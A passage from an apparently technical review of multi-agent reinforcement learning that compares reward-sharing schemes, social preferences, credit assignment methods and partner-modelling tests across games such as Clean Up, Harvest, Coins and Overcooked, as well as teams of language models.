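Individual reward gave the lowest return in all nine tasks. Since only the reward changed, it caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two published systems, which usually also differ in their algorithms and network sizes.

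The mechanism is clearest in Coins, because its payoffs are simple enough to work out. At ratio k, taking the other agent's coin is worth 1 − 2k, and leaving it is worth k if its owner soon picks it up, so taking it is better only if k is below one third. At k = 0.25, taking the coin is worth 0.5 and leaving it is worth 0.25, while at k = 0.5, taking it is worth nothing and leaving it is worth 0.5. The measured return rises almost to its maximum between these two ratios. Guo and colleagues also counted that, under individual reward, the pair picked up about 101 coins of their own colours, and a group return of 39 implies that they took about 62 of each other's. They collected as many coins as the pair with shared reward, but lost most of the value by taking each other's.

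Coop Mining needs the least reward exchange. Gold already gives each miner eight times as much reward as iron, so agents have a selfish reason to help one another, as they do with the heavy apple.

### Why full sharing is not always best

In Clean Up, agents with a shared reward earned 970, compared with 1,780 at a ratio of 0.5. The returns at 0.5 and 0.75 varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 340 and 410) that it is uncertain which ratio did better, but the gap between 1,780 and 970 is too large for this variation to explain.

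Agents at the best ratio cleaned about 107 river tiles and agents with shared reward about 110, so the extra apples seem to have come from better harvesting. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual incentive eases the credit assignment problem and discourages lazy agents. At a ratio of 0.5, an agent's own apple counts twice as much as anyone else's, which may be enough to teach it to harvest while still making it worthwhile to clean.

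In Gift Refinement, by contrast, the group earned far less with anything short of shared reward. Guo and colleagues read this as a sign of a strong incentive to free-ride, but the payoffs do not quite support that. The giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3, so a gift is worth making at any ratio above one third. Yet agents at a ratio of 0.5 earned only 299, compared with 505 for agents with shared reward. A small advantage may be hard to learn from when the giver has to find another agent first, and a larger weight on the other's reward makes the advantage easier to detect.

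The effect of shared reward can also depend on the version of a task and the algorithm. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) compares three algorithms with and without shared reward. In Harvest: Open, all three did better with shared reward, and the best, V-MPO, rose from 16.3 to 65.7. With individual reward, all three did worse than agents that moved at random, which scored 30. In Harvest: Closed, all three did worse with shared reward, and V-MPO fell from 99.4 to 26.1. A possible reason is that an agent that keeps everyone else out of a room bears the whole loss from stripping it, so it has a selfish reason to leave some apples. SocialJax has the same two rooms, but its individually rewarded agents did not reach such an outcome.

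These experiments provide very little evidence about agent modelling. Guo and colleagues measured returns and behaviour, such as tiles cleaned and apples left on the map, but did not test whether agents could predict one another. By default, all agents in a group also ran the same network, so each trained with copies of itself and had no other types of partner to distinguish.

The design also assumes that one designer controls everyone's reward. If the agents had separate owners, each owner would have to agree to the exchange. In Harvest: Open, a single agent trained on individual reward severely cut the others' returns by eating the last apples in patches they had been leaving to regrow.

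### The least exchange that a task needs

SocialJax trains a new group from scratch at each ratio, so a good result shows that agents can learn to cooperate at that ratio, but not that they would abandon selfish behaviour they had already learned. Willis and colleagues directly tested whether agents would abandon such behaviour, to estimate the self-interest level of a task.

They first trained agents with individual reward, starting with one agent and adding others one by one. Then, in nine steps, they lowered the share of its reward that each agent kept, from a 20:1 ratio of own to other's reward down to 1:1, and continued training after each step. They repeated this with five random seeds. The estimate is the largest share at which the group return was not statistically worse than the best they measured.

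| Task | Share kept | Ratio of own to other's reward | Mean group return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commons Harvest | 0.46 | 5:1 | 208 |
| Commons Harvest | 0.33 | 3:1 | 295 |
| Commons Harvest | 0.29 | 5:2 | 540 |
| Commons Harvest | 0.25 | 2:1 | 510 |
| Clean Up | 0.33 | 3:1 | 3,646 |
| Clean Up | 0.29 | 5:2 | 4,173 |
| Clean Up | 0.25 | 2:1 | 4,613 |
| Clean Up | 0.22 | 5:3 | 4,289 |

This puts the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. The returns are not comparable with those in SocialJax because episodes were twice as long. The best ratio for Clean Up was 2:1, the same as the 0.5 in SocialJax. Guo and colleagues concluded that agents in Harvest: Open need fully shared reward, because their rule requires 95% of the best return and the ratio of 0.75 reached 94%. However, that difference is well within the variation between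 runs.

In the Commons Harvest training stages, groups of two to four agents with individual reward kept the apples growing, but the orchard collapsed with five or more. An agent that eats an apple gets all of its value but shares the lost regrowth with the group, so it bears less of the damage as the group gets larger. Even after reward exchange, seven agents together collected less than one agent had collected alone. They would all have received more if six had stayed away from the apples while the seventh harvested and shared the reward.

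In recordings of Clean Up, three agents with individual reward cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared, and came back only when the apples had stopped growing. After the exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time. It ate no apples itself, but received a share of the reward from those the others ate.

Individually rewarded agents cleaned the river in this experiment, while those in SocialJax earned 0. The difference probably comes from training, because Willis and colleagues started with agents that had already learned to clean and harvest alone. An agent that starts from nothing has to clean for a while before any apple appears. If it never learns that cleaning leads to apples, the group earns nothing, whether or not its members' interests conflict. Some of the gap between 0 and 1,780 may therefore reflect how hard the task is to learn.

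In Externality Mushrooms, Willis and colleagues' version of the Mushrooms task, a red mushroom pays 1 to the eater and a green one pays 2, divided among all five agents. The task looks like a dilemma because red mushrooms pay the eater more immediately, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later, when others eat the new growth. Agents that had trained in gradually larger groups learned to eat green mushrooms with individual reward, and exchanging rewards did not help them. Agents that trained from scratch in the full group ate red mushrooms almost exclusively and earned less, even counting only their own rewards. In a task like this, a reward scheme might raise the group return just by making a good strategy easier to find, and the returns alone would not show whether it had done that or resolved a conflict of interest.

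### Rewarding a preferred division

Reward exchange adds up payoffs. Other schemes give agents a preference about how payoffs are divided. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much weight people give to their own outcomes and to other people's, and McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward. An agent with reward rᵢ compares it with the average reward of the others, r̄₋ᵢ, by calculating an angle,

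θᵢ = arctan(r̄₋ᵢ / rᵢ),

and maximises

rᵢ − w · |θ* − θᵢ|,

where θ* is the angle that the agent prefers and w sets how much this matters. If A has picked three apples and B one, A's angle is about 18° and B's about 72°. A target of 0° describes an agent that wants everything for itself, 45° one that wants equal shares, and 90° an altruist. The agent needs to observe the average reward of the others.

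Guo and colleagues trained groups at five target angles. These are the group returns for four of their tasks.

| Task | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean Up | 0.02 | 0.06 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Harvest: Open | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Coins | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Gift Refinement | 104 | 105 | 105 | 107 | 228 |

Altruistic agents earned the most in every task, but the return did not rise steadily with the angle. In Harvest: Open, agents with a target of 45°, which corresponds to equal rewards, earned less than selfish ones. The angle depends only on the ratio between rewards, so a group can meet this target even if it strips the orchard in the first minutes and has nothing left to harvest. The same target works in Coins because taking the wrong coin immediately makes the two rewards unequal. The sweep also somewhat favours the altruistic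 agents, since Guo and colleagues chose w to suit a target of 90° and kept it for the other angles.

### Mixed populations

McKee and colleagues asked whether having different preferences helps agents. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or a variant of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. All agents had the same target angle in some populations, while in others the angles varied around a mean.

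| Population | Harvest return | Harvest equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

An equality score of 1 means that all agents earned the same, and a score of 0 means that one agent earned everything. The uniform altruists had high returns but divided them very unequally. Most of them worked for the group, and a few specialised in eating the apples, which was necessary for any agent to be rewarded. The mixed population with a mean of 75° avoided this split and, in Cleanup, earned more than three times as much.

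It is less clear that the diversity was responsible. McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the mixed group differs from the altruists in both its average preference and its spread. At 45°, where they trained both uniform and mixed populations, the differences in return are small compared with the variation between runs. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread went with a higher median return in Harvest when the mean angle was high, but they found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup. The sweep in SocialJax provides some indirect evidence that diversity helped. A uniform group there did worse at 67.5° than at 90°, so a lower average angle is unlikely to explain the mixed group's advantage.

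### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues used a different preference, inequity aversion, which economists had developed to explain why people in experiments turn down unfair offers or punish free riders. Agent i maximises

rᵢ − α/(n − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards gradually fade. The α term is a penalty for being behind the others, a simple version of envy. The β term is a penalty for being ahead, a simple version of guilt. If A has three apples and B one, guilt costs A 2β and envy costs B 2α. Agents have to observe the running total of every player at every step.

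The two penalties helped in different games. In Cleanup, guilt led groups of five to settle into having two agents clean regularly. An agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, since this makes apples for others to eat. Envy did not help, because punishing a free rider does not make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, envy worked better than guilt. Agents in these games can fine one another with a beam that takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, and envious agents used it on those who took too much. One envious agent out of five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, an exception to the rule that a designer must control every agent's reward. However, the group lost a large part of its harvest to fines. Guilt required no fines, but most of the group had to have it, because selfish agents could easily exploit a guilty minority.

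Hughes and colleagues also tested why the penalties work. When they delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. Part of the trouble with individual reward in these games is therefore timing. An agent gets its apple now but loses the orchard hundreds of steps later, when the learning algorithm has difficulty connecting the loss with the apple, whereas guilt and envy provide a signal straight away.

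Immediate reward can also be a misleading measure of how well an agent is doing, since an agent that has just cleaned the river has earned little even if apples are about to grow for it. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, applied a combination of altruism and fairness to expected future returns instead. Their agents earned more than inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and Harvest, and their earnings were more equal.

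### Cooperating without seeing others' rewards

In a simulator, every agent can observe the rewards of all the others. Outside a simulator, this information is often missing. Competing manufacturers of self-driving cars, for example, have no reason to publish what their cars are maximising. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) let each agent learn a model of its own reward and use it to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees them do. An agent that has learned that eating an apple gives a reward of 1 assumes that other agents also get 1 for eating an apple. The method still needs the other agents' observations and actions during training.

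In Clean Up with five agents, groups using these estimates collected about as many apples as groups that knew the true rewards. The highest return, 1,530 apples, came from agents that added the others' true rewards to their own, but the lowest-earning agent in those groups got nothing, and the two lowest-earning agents did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but shared both the cleaning and the apples almost equally. They did better than inequity-averse agents with true rewards because Mohamed and colleagues had also given them an estimate of what each agent would earn later, so they did not treat an agent as worse off just because it was cleaning.

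The estimates of other agents' rewards failed when agents could see only part of the map, and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. In Commons Harvest, agents given the others' true rewards earned more than those using estimates, but almost all of the extra reward went to one agent. If some agents valued apples at twice the usual amount, the others could not detect it, because each agent assumed the others valued apples as it did.

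A model of another agent's reward is a simple kind of agent modelling, but Mohamed and colleagues built one into their agents, so its presence does not show that any reward would lead agents to develop such a model. The agents also used it only to learn, and once trained, each chose its actions from its own observation alone.

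## Experiments that vary the reward in team tasks

In a team task, all agents succeed or fail together, as when a group of drones has to inspect every turbine on a wind farm. The agents have no conflict of interest for a shared reward to remove. Rewarding every agent for the team's result can work badly, even though it seems the obvious choice, because that result contains little information about what each agent did.

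### Ten agents and one reward

Suppose ten agents pick apples, and each agent's harvest varies independently between episodes with a standard deviation of 3. One agent tries a new route that brings in one more apple on average and does not affect the other agents' harvests. Under individual reward, it has to detect a gain of 1 against noise of 3. If the shared reward is the team's total harvest, the gain is still 1, but all ten harvests vary, so the noise is 3 × √10, or about 9.5. Using the average instead of the total divides both the gain and the noise by ten, so the gain is just as hard to detect.

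| | Individual reward | Shared reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gain from the new route | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 3 | 9.5 |
| Chance that one episode on the new route pays more than one on the old | 59% | 53% |
| Episodes on each route before the gain is twice its standard error | 72 | 720 |

The other nine agents are also learning, so their harvests drift over those 720 episodes, and the agent may mistake the drift for an effect of its own route.

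Noise of this kind slows learning but does not change which behaviour is best, so with enough episodes the agent would still find the better route. A shared reward can also lead agents to settle on poor behaviour that longer training does not fix.

### How lazy agents arise

Suppose agent A already picks ten apples per episode and agent B is untrained. When B tries to help, it picks one apple but gets in A's way, so A picks two fewer. The team collects nine apples if B tries and ten if B stands still, so a shared reward trains B to stand still. With practice, B might have picked eight apples without obstructing A, but it stops practising long before that. Under individual reward, B receives 1 for trying and 0 for standing still, so it keeps trying.

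B becomes a lazy agent here even though the rewards contain no noise. It has no selfish motive either, since standing still is the best thing it can do for the team at its current skill level.

### Drones, foragers and cooks

*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026) compared the two rewards in a simulation where drones had to finish a set of tasks and return to base before their batteries ran out. On a 5 × 5 grid with two to ten drones, success rates were similar under the two rewards, but drones with individual reward needed fewer steps.

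The gap between individual and shared reward grew with scale. Li and Li enlarged the grid in stages to 8 × 8 and raised the number of drones from 10 to 26, so that tasks always covered about 40% of the grid. With individual reward, the drones completed nearly 100% of missions at every size. With shared reward, they could still do the task on the small grid, though less efficiently, but their success rate fell steeply as the grid grew. On the larger grids, training failed to converge and missions took close to the limit of 600 steps.

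Li and Li attribute the result to credit assignment, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. However, they enlarged the map and the team together, and an untrained drone also takes longer to find a task by chance on a larger map. They had tuned the training settings on drones with individual reward, which may have favoured those drones.

The individual reward also let a drone gain very little at the team's expense. The drones moved one after another, and each was rewarded for the progress its own move made on the team's tasks, much like a difference reward. A bonus for unused battery came only once all tasks were complete. The result therefore mainly shows the value of giving each drone clear credit for its own contribution.

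Individual reward did worse in level-based foraging, a grid game in which some food is too heavy for one agent. In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) trained agents on six versions of the game with two common algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO. In IPPO, each agent learns independently, while in MAPPO a central network that receives information about all the agents helps to train them. The last column gives the results of Le and Ta's own method, which combines the two kinds of reward.

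| Learner | Individual reward | Shared reward | Dependence graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Le and Ta found that individual reward often led to faster learning, especially with many agents, but that the agents could settle on worse behaviour when collecting the food required cooperation. Shared reward was slower but more reliable. In a second task, where agents spread out over a map, shared reward worked well for small teams but did worse than individual reward for larger ones.

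An individual reward can also go to the wrong agent. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, a counter separates two chefs, and one has to pass ingredients across it for the other to cook. The game's built-in bonus for putting an ingredient in the pot goes only to the chef at the pot. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, trained pairs of chefs who always split the reward for delivering a soup. The pairs learned to cooperate when they also split the bonuses for intermediate steps equally, but not when each bonus went to the chef who acted. The delivery reward gave the chef passing ingredients a reason to help in both cases, but untrained chefs rarely complete all the steps required for a delivery. Much longer training might therefore have narrowed the difference.

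### Sharing part of the reward

A designer can also mix the two rewards or change the mixture during training. OpenAI did this for OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the five-a-side video game Dota 2 in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a weight called "team spirit", which runs from 0 for individual reward to 1 for shared reward. OpenAI found that a lower team spirit early in training reduced the noise in the gradient, so the heroes got clearer feedback and learned to fight faster. Every hero also received a reward for winning the match, so the heroes had a common interest in the result even at a team spirit of 0.

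In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) studied how the reward affects agents' final behaviour. They divided six agents in Clean Up, the river-and-orchard game, into three teams of two. Each agent's "credo" is a set of three weights that add up to 1, applied to its own reward, its team's average reward and the average reward of all six agents. Clean Up is a social dilemma, but when all six agents receive the same reward they have no conflict of interest, so any remaining shortfall must have another cause.

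| Weight on own reward | Weight on team | Weight on all six | Mean reward per agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

Radke and colleagues tried 21 combinations, and purely individual reward gave the lowest return. But agents that put a fifth of the weight on their own reward earned 33% more than agents that shared everything, and those that mostly shared with one teammate earned 30% more. The researchers averaged returns over the last quarter of training, so these are differences in what the agents ended up doing.

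In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned the river and only two picked apples. With a small weight on their own reward, two cleaned and four picked. Under full sharing, the team had more cleaners than it needed, but the shared reward gave none of them a clear signal to switch to picking. At the best setting, an agent's own apple counted 2.5 times as much as another agent's, close to the 2:1 ratio that worked best in the Clean Up experiments with seven agents.

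Radke and colleagues suspect that credit assignment is the cause, because the problem was worse when more agents shared a reward. They did not test this directly, for instance by giving the agents difference rewards. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), an earlier paper, reports a result consistent with this explanation. Six agents in teams of two or three, which shared reward fully within each team but not between teams, earned more than six agents with either individual reward or reward shared among all six.

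### Counterfactual baselines

Other methods keep the shared reward and try to work out each agent's contribution during training. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), from 2018, does this in three steps:

1. A central network called a critic, which sees what all the agents do, learns to estimate the team's return Q(s, a) for each joint action a in state s.
2. For each agent, the algorithm keeps the other agents' actions fixed and averages the critic's estimates over everything that this agent could have done, weighted by its current policy. This average is the counterfactual baseline.
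3. It subtracts the baseline from the estimate for the action that the agent took, and uses the difference to update the agent's policy.

In symbols, agent i learns from

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | oᵢ) · Q(s, a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ),

where oᵢ is what the agent observes and the sum runs over its possible actions a′ᵢ.

Suppose the critic predicts that the ten apple pickers will collect 51 apples if one of them takes the new route and 50 if it takes the old one. If that agent chooses each route half the time, the baseline is 50.5, so the new route scores +0.5 and the old one −0.5. The 45 or so apples that the others pick cancel out. The calculation resembles a difference reward, with the agent's average behaviour as the default and a learned estimate in place of a simulator. But the critic still has to learn from the noisy team reward, and the agents get poor guidance until its estimates are good.

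### Value decomposition

Value decomposition gives each agent its own value function and trains all of them together so that their sum matches the team's return:

Q_total = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ.

If A's work adds 3 to the team's return and B's work adds 2, the team gets 0, 2, 3 or 5, depending on who works. Once the algorithm has trained on all four cases, the sum of the agents' values fits the returns only if working is worth 3 more than idling for A and 2 more for B, so each agent gets separate credit from a single reward. QMIX, a later version, replaces the sum with a network whose output never falls when one agent's value rises, which lets it represent more kinds of task.

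The sum fails when the value of an action depends heavily on what a partner does. In Claus and Boutilier's game with a penalty of −100, the best additive fit to random play ranks action 2 highest for both agents, which is the same poor choice that independent learners make. More data from random play would not change this ranking.

### Local rewards and dependence graphs

COMA and value decomposition are meant to recover information that is lost when agents share a reward. If the environment rewards each agent separately, as in the orchard, a designer can keep those rewards separate and decide which of them each agent should learn from. Le and Ta do this with a graph of which agents can affect one another.

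At each time step, the graph has an arrow from agent j to agent i if j can affect i's next state. Influence can also pass through a third agent over several steps. The method finds the earliest time when j's current action could affect i, and counts i's rewards towards that action only from then on. If two foragers are so far apart that neither can affect the other for three steps, the first one's action cannot change what the second earns during those steps, so leaving those rewards out removes noise without biasing the gradient. The method reduces to individual reward if no agent ever affects another, and to shared reward if every agent affects every other at each step.

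Le and Ta prove an upper bound on the number of samples that policy-gradient learning needs. For N agents that never interact, their bound is smaller than the one for shared reward by a factor of about N, which matches the factor of ten for ten agents in the apple example. The advantage disappears when all agents are tightly connected.

In most tasks the graph isn't known in advance, so the method has to learn it. One network predicts agent j's action from j's own state, and another is also given agent i's state before and after the action. If the second network predicts clearly better, j's action must have affected i, and the method adds an arrow to the graph. In the foraging game, learned graphs worked almost as well as graphs that Le and Ta drew by hand, and the method did better than both kinds of reward. In SMAClite, a combat game, it gave no improvement. The method assumes that agents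 can tell from their own surroundings who might affect them, and it largely ignores influence that comes from an agent's position rather than its actions.

### Hidden gifts

Credit assignment becomes harder still when agents cannot see that others have helped them. Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a small task of this kind. Two agents on a 4 × 4 grid each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 if both doors are open. To earn the shared reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it. Keeping the key brings no benefit, so the agents have no conflict of interest at that point. But each agent sees only the squares around it, and one that finds the key cannot tell whether the other has already used it.

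Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, including COMA, QMIX, MAPPO and plain policy gradients. All of them ended up opening both doors less often than agents that moved at random, which succeeded in only a few per cent of episodes. Some, such as MAPPO, learned to open their own door and then kept the key. COMA and the value decomposition methods mostly failed to open even one door. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help.

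Showing each agent its own last action did help. The agents had memory, so they could now connect a reward for both doors with having dropped the key earlier. The plain policy-gradient agents then succeeded far more often than chance, without needing information about their partner, while COMA, QMIX and MAPPO still failed. Malenfant and Richards do not know why MAPPO failed, but suspect the limit it places on the size of each policy update.

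Their success rate still varied widely between runs, partly because the value of dropping the key depends on whether the other agent has learned to use it, which changes during training. A correction to the gradient that accounts for this made learning steadier. The best version used only the agent's own policy as a stand-in for its partner's.

Malenfant and Richards also removed each part of the reward in turn. With only the individual reward for opening a door, the agents never opened both doors. With only the shared reward, they sometimes opened both, but much less often than with both rewards. An agent needs the individual reward to learn what the key is for and the shared reward to learn to give it up. Rewarding agents for dropping the key after use made them learn faster, but penalising them for holding on to it taught them to avoid the key.

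### Teams of language models

Developers now train teams of language models in a similar way, with one reward for the final answer. In the ReMA system, one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and a second carries out the steps. They take turns, and both receive a reward if the answer is right. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that the second agent came to contribute little, often replying with a blank or a summary of the plan and leaving the planner to do the reasoning.

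One study measured laziness by blocking the model's attention to one agent's message and recording how much the next message changed. By this measure, the second agent's influence fell almost to zero during training, and the pair's score on a set of 500 problems dropped from 75.0 to 74.4. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score only to 75.6.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the learning rule, which divides each update by the number of turns in the conversation. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn gets a weight of one half in the first and one quarter in the second. Training therefore favours short conversations, and conversations with a lazy agent tend to be short. Zhang and colleagues argue that the rule also favours short conversations when the answer is wrong, but this seems mistaken, since dividing by fewer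 turns makes a penalty larger.

The fix removes the division, rewards messages that influence what follows, and lets the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. The table shows scores for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Average over seven benchmarks | Olympiad problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 55.08 | 48.60 |
| ReMA, shared outcome reward | 51.97 | 42.58 |
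| Full repair | 58.43 | 52.34 |
| Repair, but keeping the division by turns | – | 47.85 |
| Repair, but without credit for influence | – | 45.31 |

ReMA, the unmodified team, did worse than one agent working alone. Its reward also collapsed to zero after about 150 training steps, while the modified team's stayed stable. Removing the credit for influence hurt performance more than restoring the division in the learning rule, so the learning rule does not explain all of the laziness. Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution, though, because a confidently wrong message can influence the next message as much as a correct one can.

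*Who Deserves the Reward?* presents SHARP, a method for training a planner that assigns research questions to worker agents. SHARP scores each worker by masking its part of the record and checking whether the final answer is still right. The planner's credit depends on the average of its workers' positive scores. SHARP approximates the Shapley value by removing each worker once from the full team, so the worker scores are closer to difference rewards than to true Shapley values.

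On four question-answering benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.56, compared with 30.81 for the best system that gave all agents the same outcome reward. SHARP also rewards correct tool use, which may explain part of the gain. On one of the benchmarks, accuracy was 47.00 without individual credit, 47.60 with credit for the planner only, 48.00 with credit for the workers only and 50.76 with both. Most of that gain evidently required the planner and workers to improve together.

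The share of calls to workers that made the answer worse fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share that improved it rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. The remaining calls, more than four in five, did not change whether the answer was right.

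## Tests of whether cooperating agents model their partners

A team can earn a high group return because its members predict one another or because they have learned a single routine together. To tell these apart, researchers examine the internals of the trained networks or give the agents partners they did not train with.

### Overcooked

Much of this work uses Overcooked, an environment that Carroll, Shah and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both chefs 20 points, so the reward is shared.

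The kitchen's layout determines what the chefs have to coordinate. In Cramped Room, they mainly have to keep out of each other's way. Coordination Ring is a loop, so chefs who walk in opposite directions collide. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

### Reading a partner's abilities from memory

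Mon-Williams and colleagues used this game for the soup experiments mentioned earlier. Their agent was a recurrent network that updated a memory of 128 numbers at every step.

The partners were fixed programs that could either prepare ingredients or serve soup. Each had to wait a set number of steps between actions, from 1 to 9 in training, with separate waits for the two jobs. The agent met a new partner in each episode and could use an extra action to tell it which job to do. If a partner was quick at preparing and slow at serving, the agent did best by telling it to prepare ingredients.

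To train their linear probes, the researchers recorded the agent's memory during many episodes and labelled each recording with the partner's true speed at one of the jobs. A probe gives every possible speed a score, which is a weighted sum of the 128 numbers, and predicts the speed with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's weights to fit the labels while the agent's network stays fixed. The researchers then tested the probe on episodes it was not trained on. A weighted sum can do very little computation, so if the probe succeeds, the agent's network has probably done most of the computation needed to infer the speed.

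Mon-Williams and colleagues probed agents from three training conditions, each with 46 partners in five layouts.

| Partners in training | Could the agent assign jobs? | Partner's speed in memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varied | Yes | Easiest to read |
| Always the same | Yes | Harder |
| Varied | No | Hardest |

At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose in all three conditions as the agent saw more of its partner. Agents that trained with many partners but could not assign jobs held less information about a partner's speed in memory than agents that trained with only one partner. Speed mattered less to them because they could not respond to it by changing the partner's job. Similarly, when the researchers made the agent itself faster, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities.

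The agents' behaviour fits the probe results. Agents that had trained with varied partners delivered more soup than those that had trained with a single partner, and they gave each partner more of the job that partner was faster at. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through the episode with one that had the opposite strengths. The agent moved the new partner to the other job, and soup production recovered.

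A third experiment used "blind" agents, which could sense only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners only prepared ingredients, and some acted at random almost all the time. Blind agents that had trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. These scores show that the agents adapted but, unlike probe results, do not show what their memories held. They also suggest that an agent can benefit from knowing its partner's abilities without controlling the partner's job, since these agents could respond by changing their own work.

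The probe results have limits. Mon-Williams and colleagues kept only the best of five training runs for each layout, so the results describe agents that had learned well. The same 46 partners also appeared in both the training and test episodes for the probes, so a probe could have learned to recognise individual partners rather than to detect speed in general. Random numbers are also a weak baseline, because even an untrained recurrent network would retain some information about what its partner had done.

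Because the agents shared a reward throughout, the experiment isolates the effects of partner variety and influence but cannot show whether individual reward would have produced weaker models of partners.

### Why readable information may go unused

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the agent does. Suppose a chef remembers how many onions were in the pot at each of the last few steps, and uses this to decide when to fetch a dish. A probe could work out from these counts how fast the partner adds onions, even if the chef never uses that speed. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may store the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

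Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) ran into a related problem in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, where they trained three agents with a shared reward to cover three landmarks, one each. With standard training, the agents settled on a fixed division of the landmarks. In one run, agent 3 went to landmark 3 in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could predict its goal almost perfectly by always predicting landmark 3.

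The researchers therefore probed agents that had trained with their places shuffled in each episode, which prevented such fixed habits. A probe on one agent's first hidden layer predicted where another agent would end up with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. A probe on the agent's raw observations did worse. Because these agents had no memory, the hidden layer could only contain information already in the observation, but it made that information easier to read.

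Matiisen and colleagues also paired single agents with two partners that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. Agent 3 from the standard run completed the task 78% of the time when its usual landmark was free, but only 5% and 2% of the time when it had to take one of the other two. Agents trained with shuffling did about as well with these partners as with their training partners. Both kinds of agent had the same shared reward, so the reward does not explain the difference.

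Replacing the partner mid-episode is one way to check whether an agent uses what it knows. A more direct test would copy the memory an agent formed with a fast server into an agent working with a slow one, then check whether the second agent assigned its partner to serving. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest such memory transplants as future work, to see whether they help an agent that meets the same partner again.

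### Teams that fail with new partners

In self-play, an agent trains alongside copies of itself, so even with a shared reward it can memorise a good reply to them instead of learning to recognise who it is working with.

Carroll and colleagues trained some Overcooked agents by self-play and others in small populations that learned together. Both kinds did very well with the partners they had trained with, but much worse with a program that imitated human players. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top one. When a human filled the bottom pot, they stood waiting at the top. In Coordination Ring, agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

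Agents trained with a different imitation of human play did much better. Carroll and colleagues then tested three kinds of agent with 60 people. The agents trained with imitated human play did best in three of the five layouts and roughly matched the best of the others in the remaining two. Their advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the agents' habits. The researchers also used each agent's policy to predict what the human would do next. The self-play policies predicted people poorly, while the imitation of human play did reasonably well.

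Similar problems arise in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was playable, a convention no human would guess. Agents in competitive games can also overfit to their training opponents.

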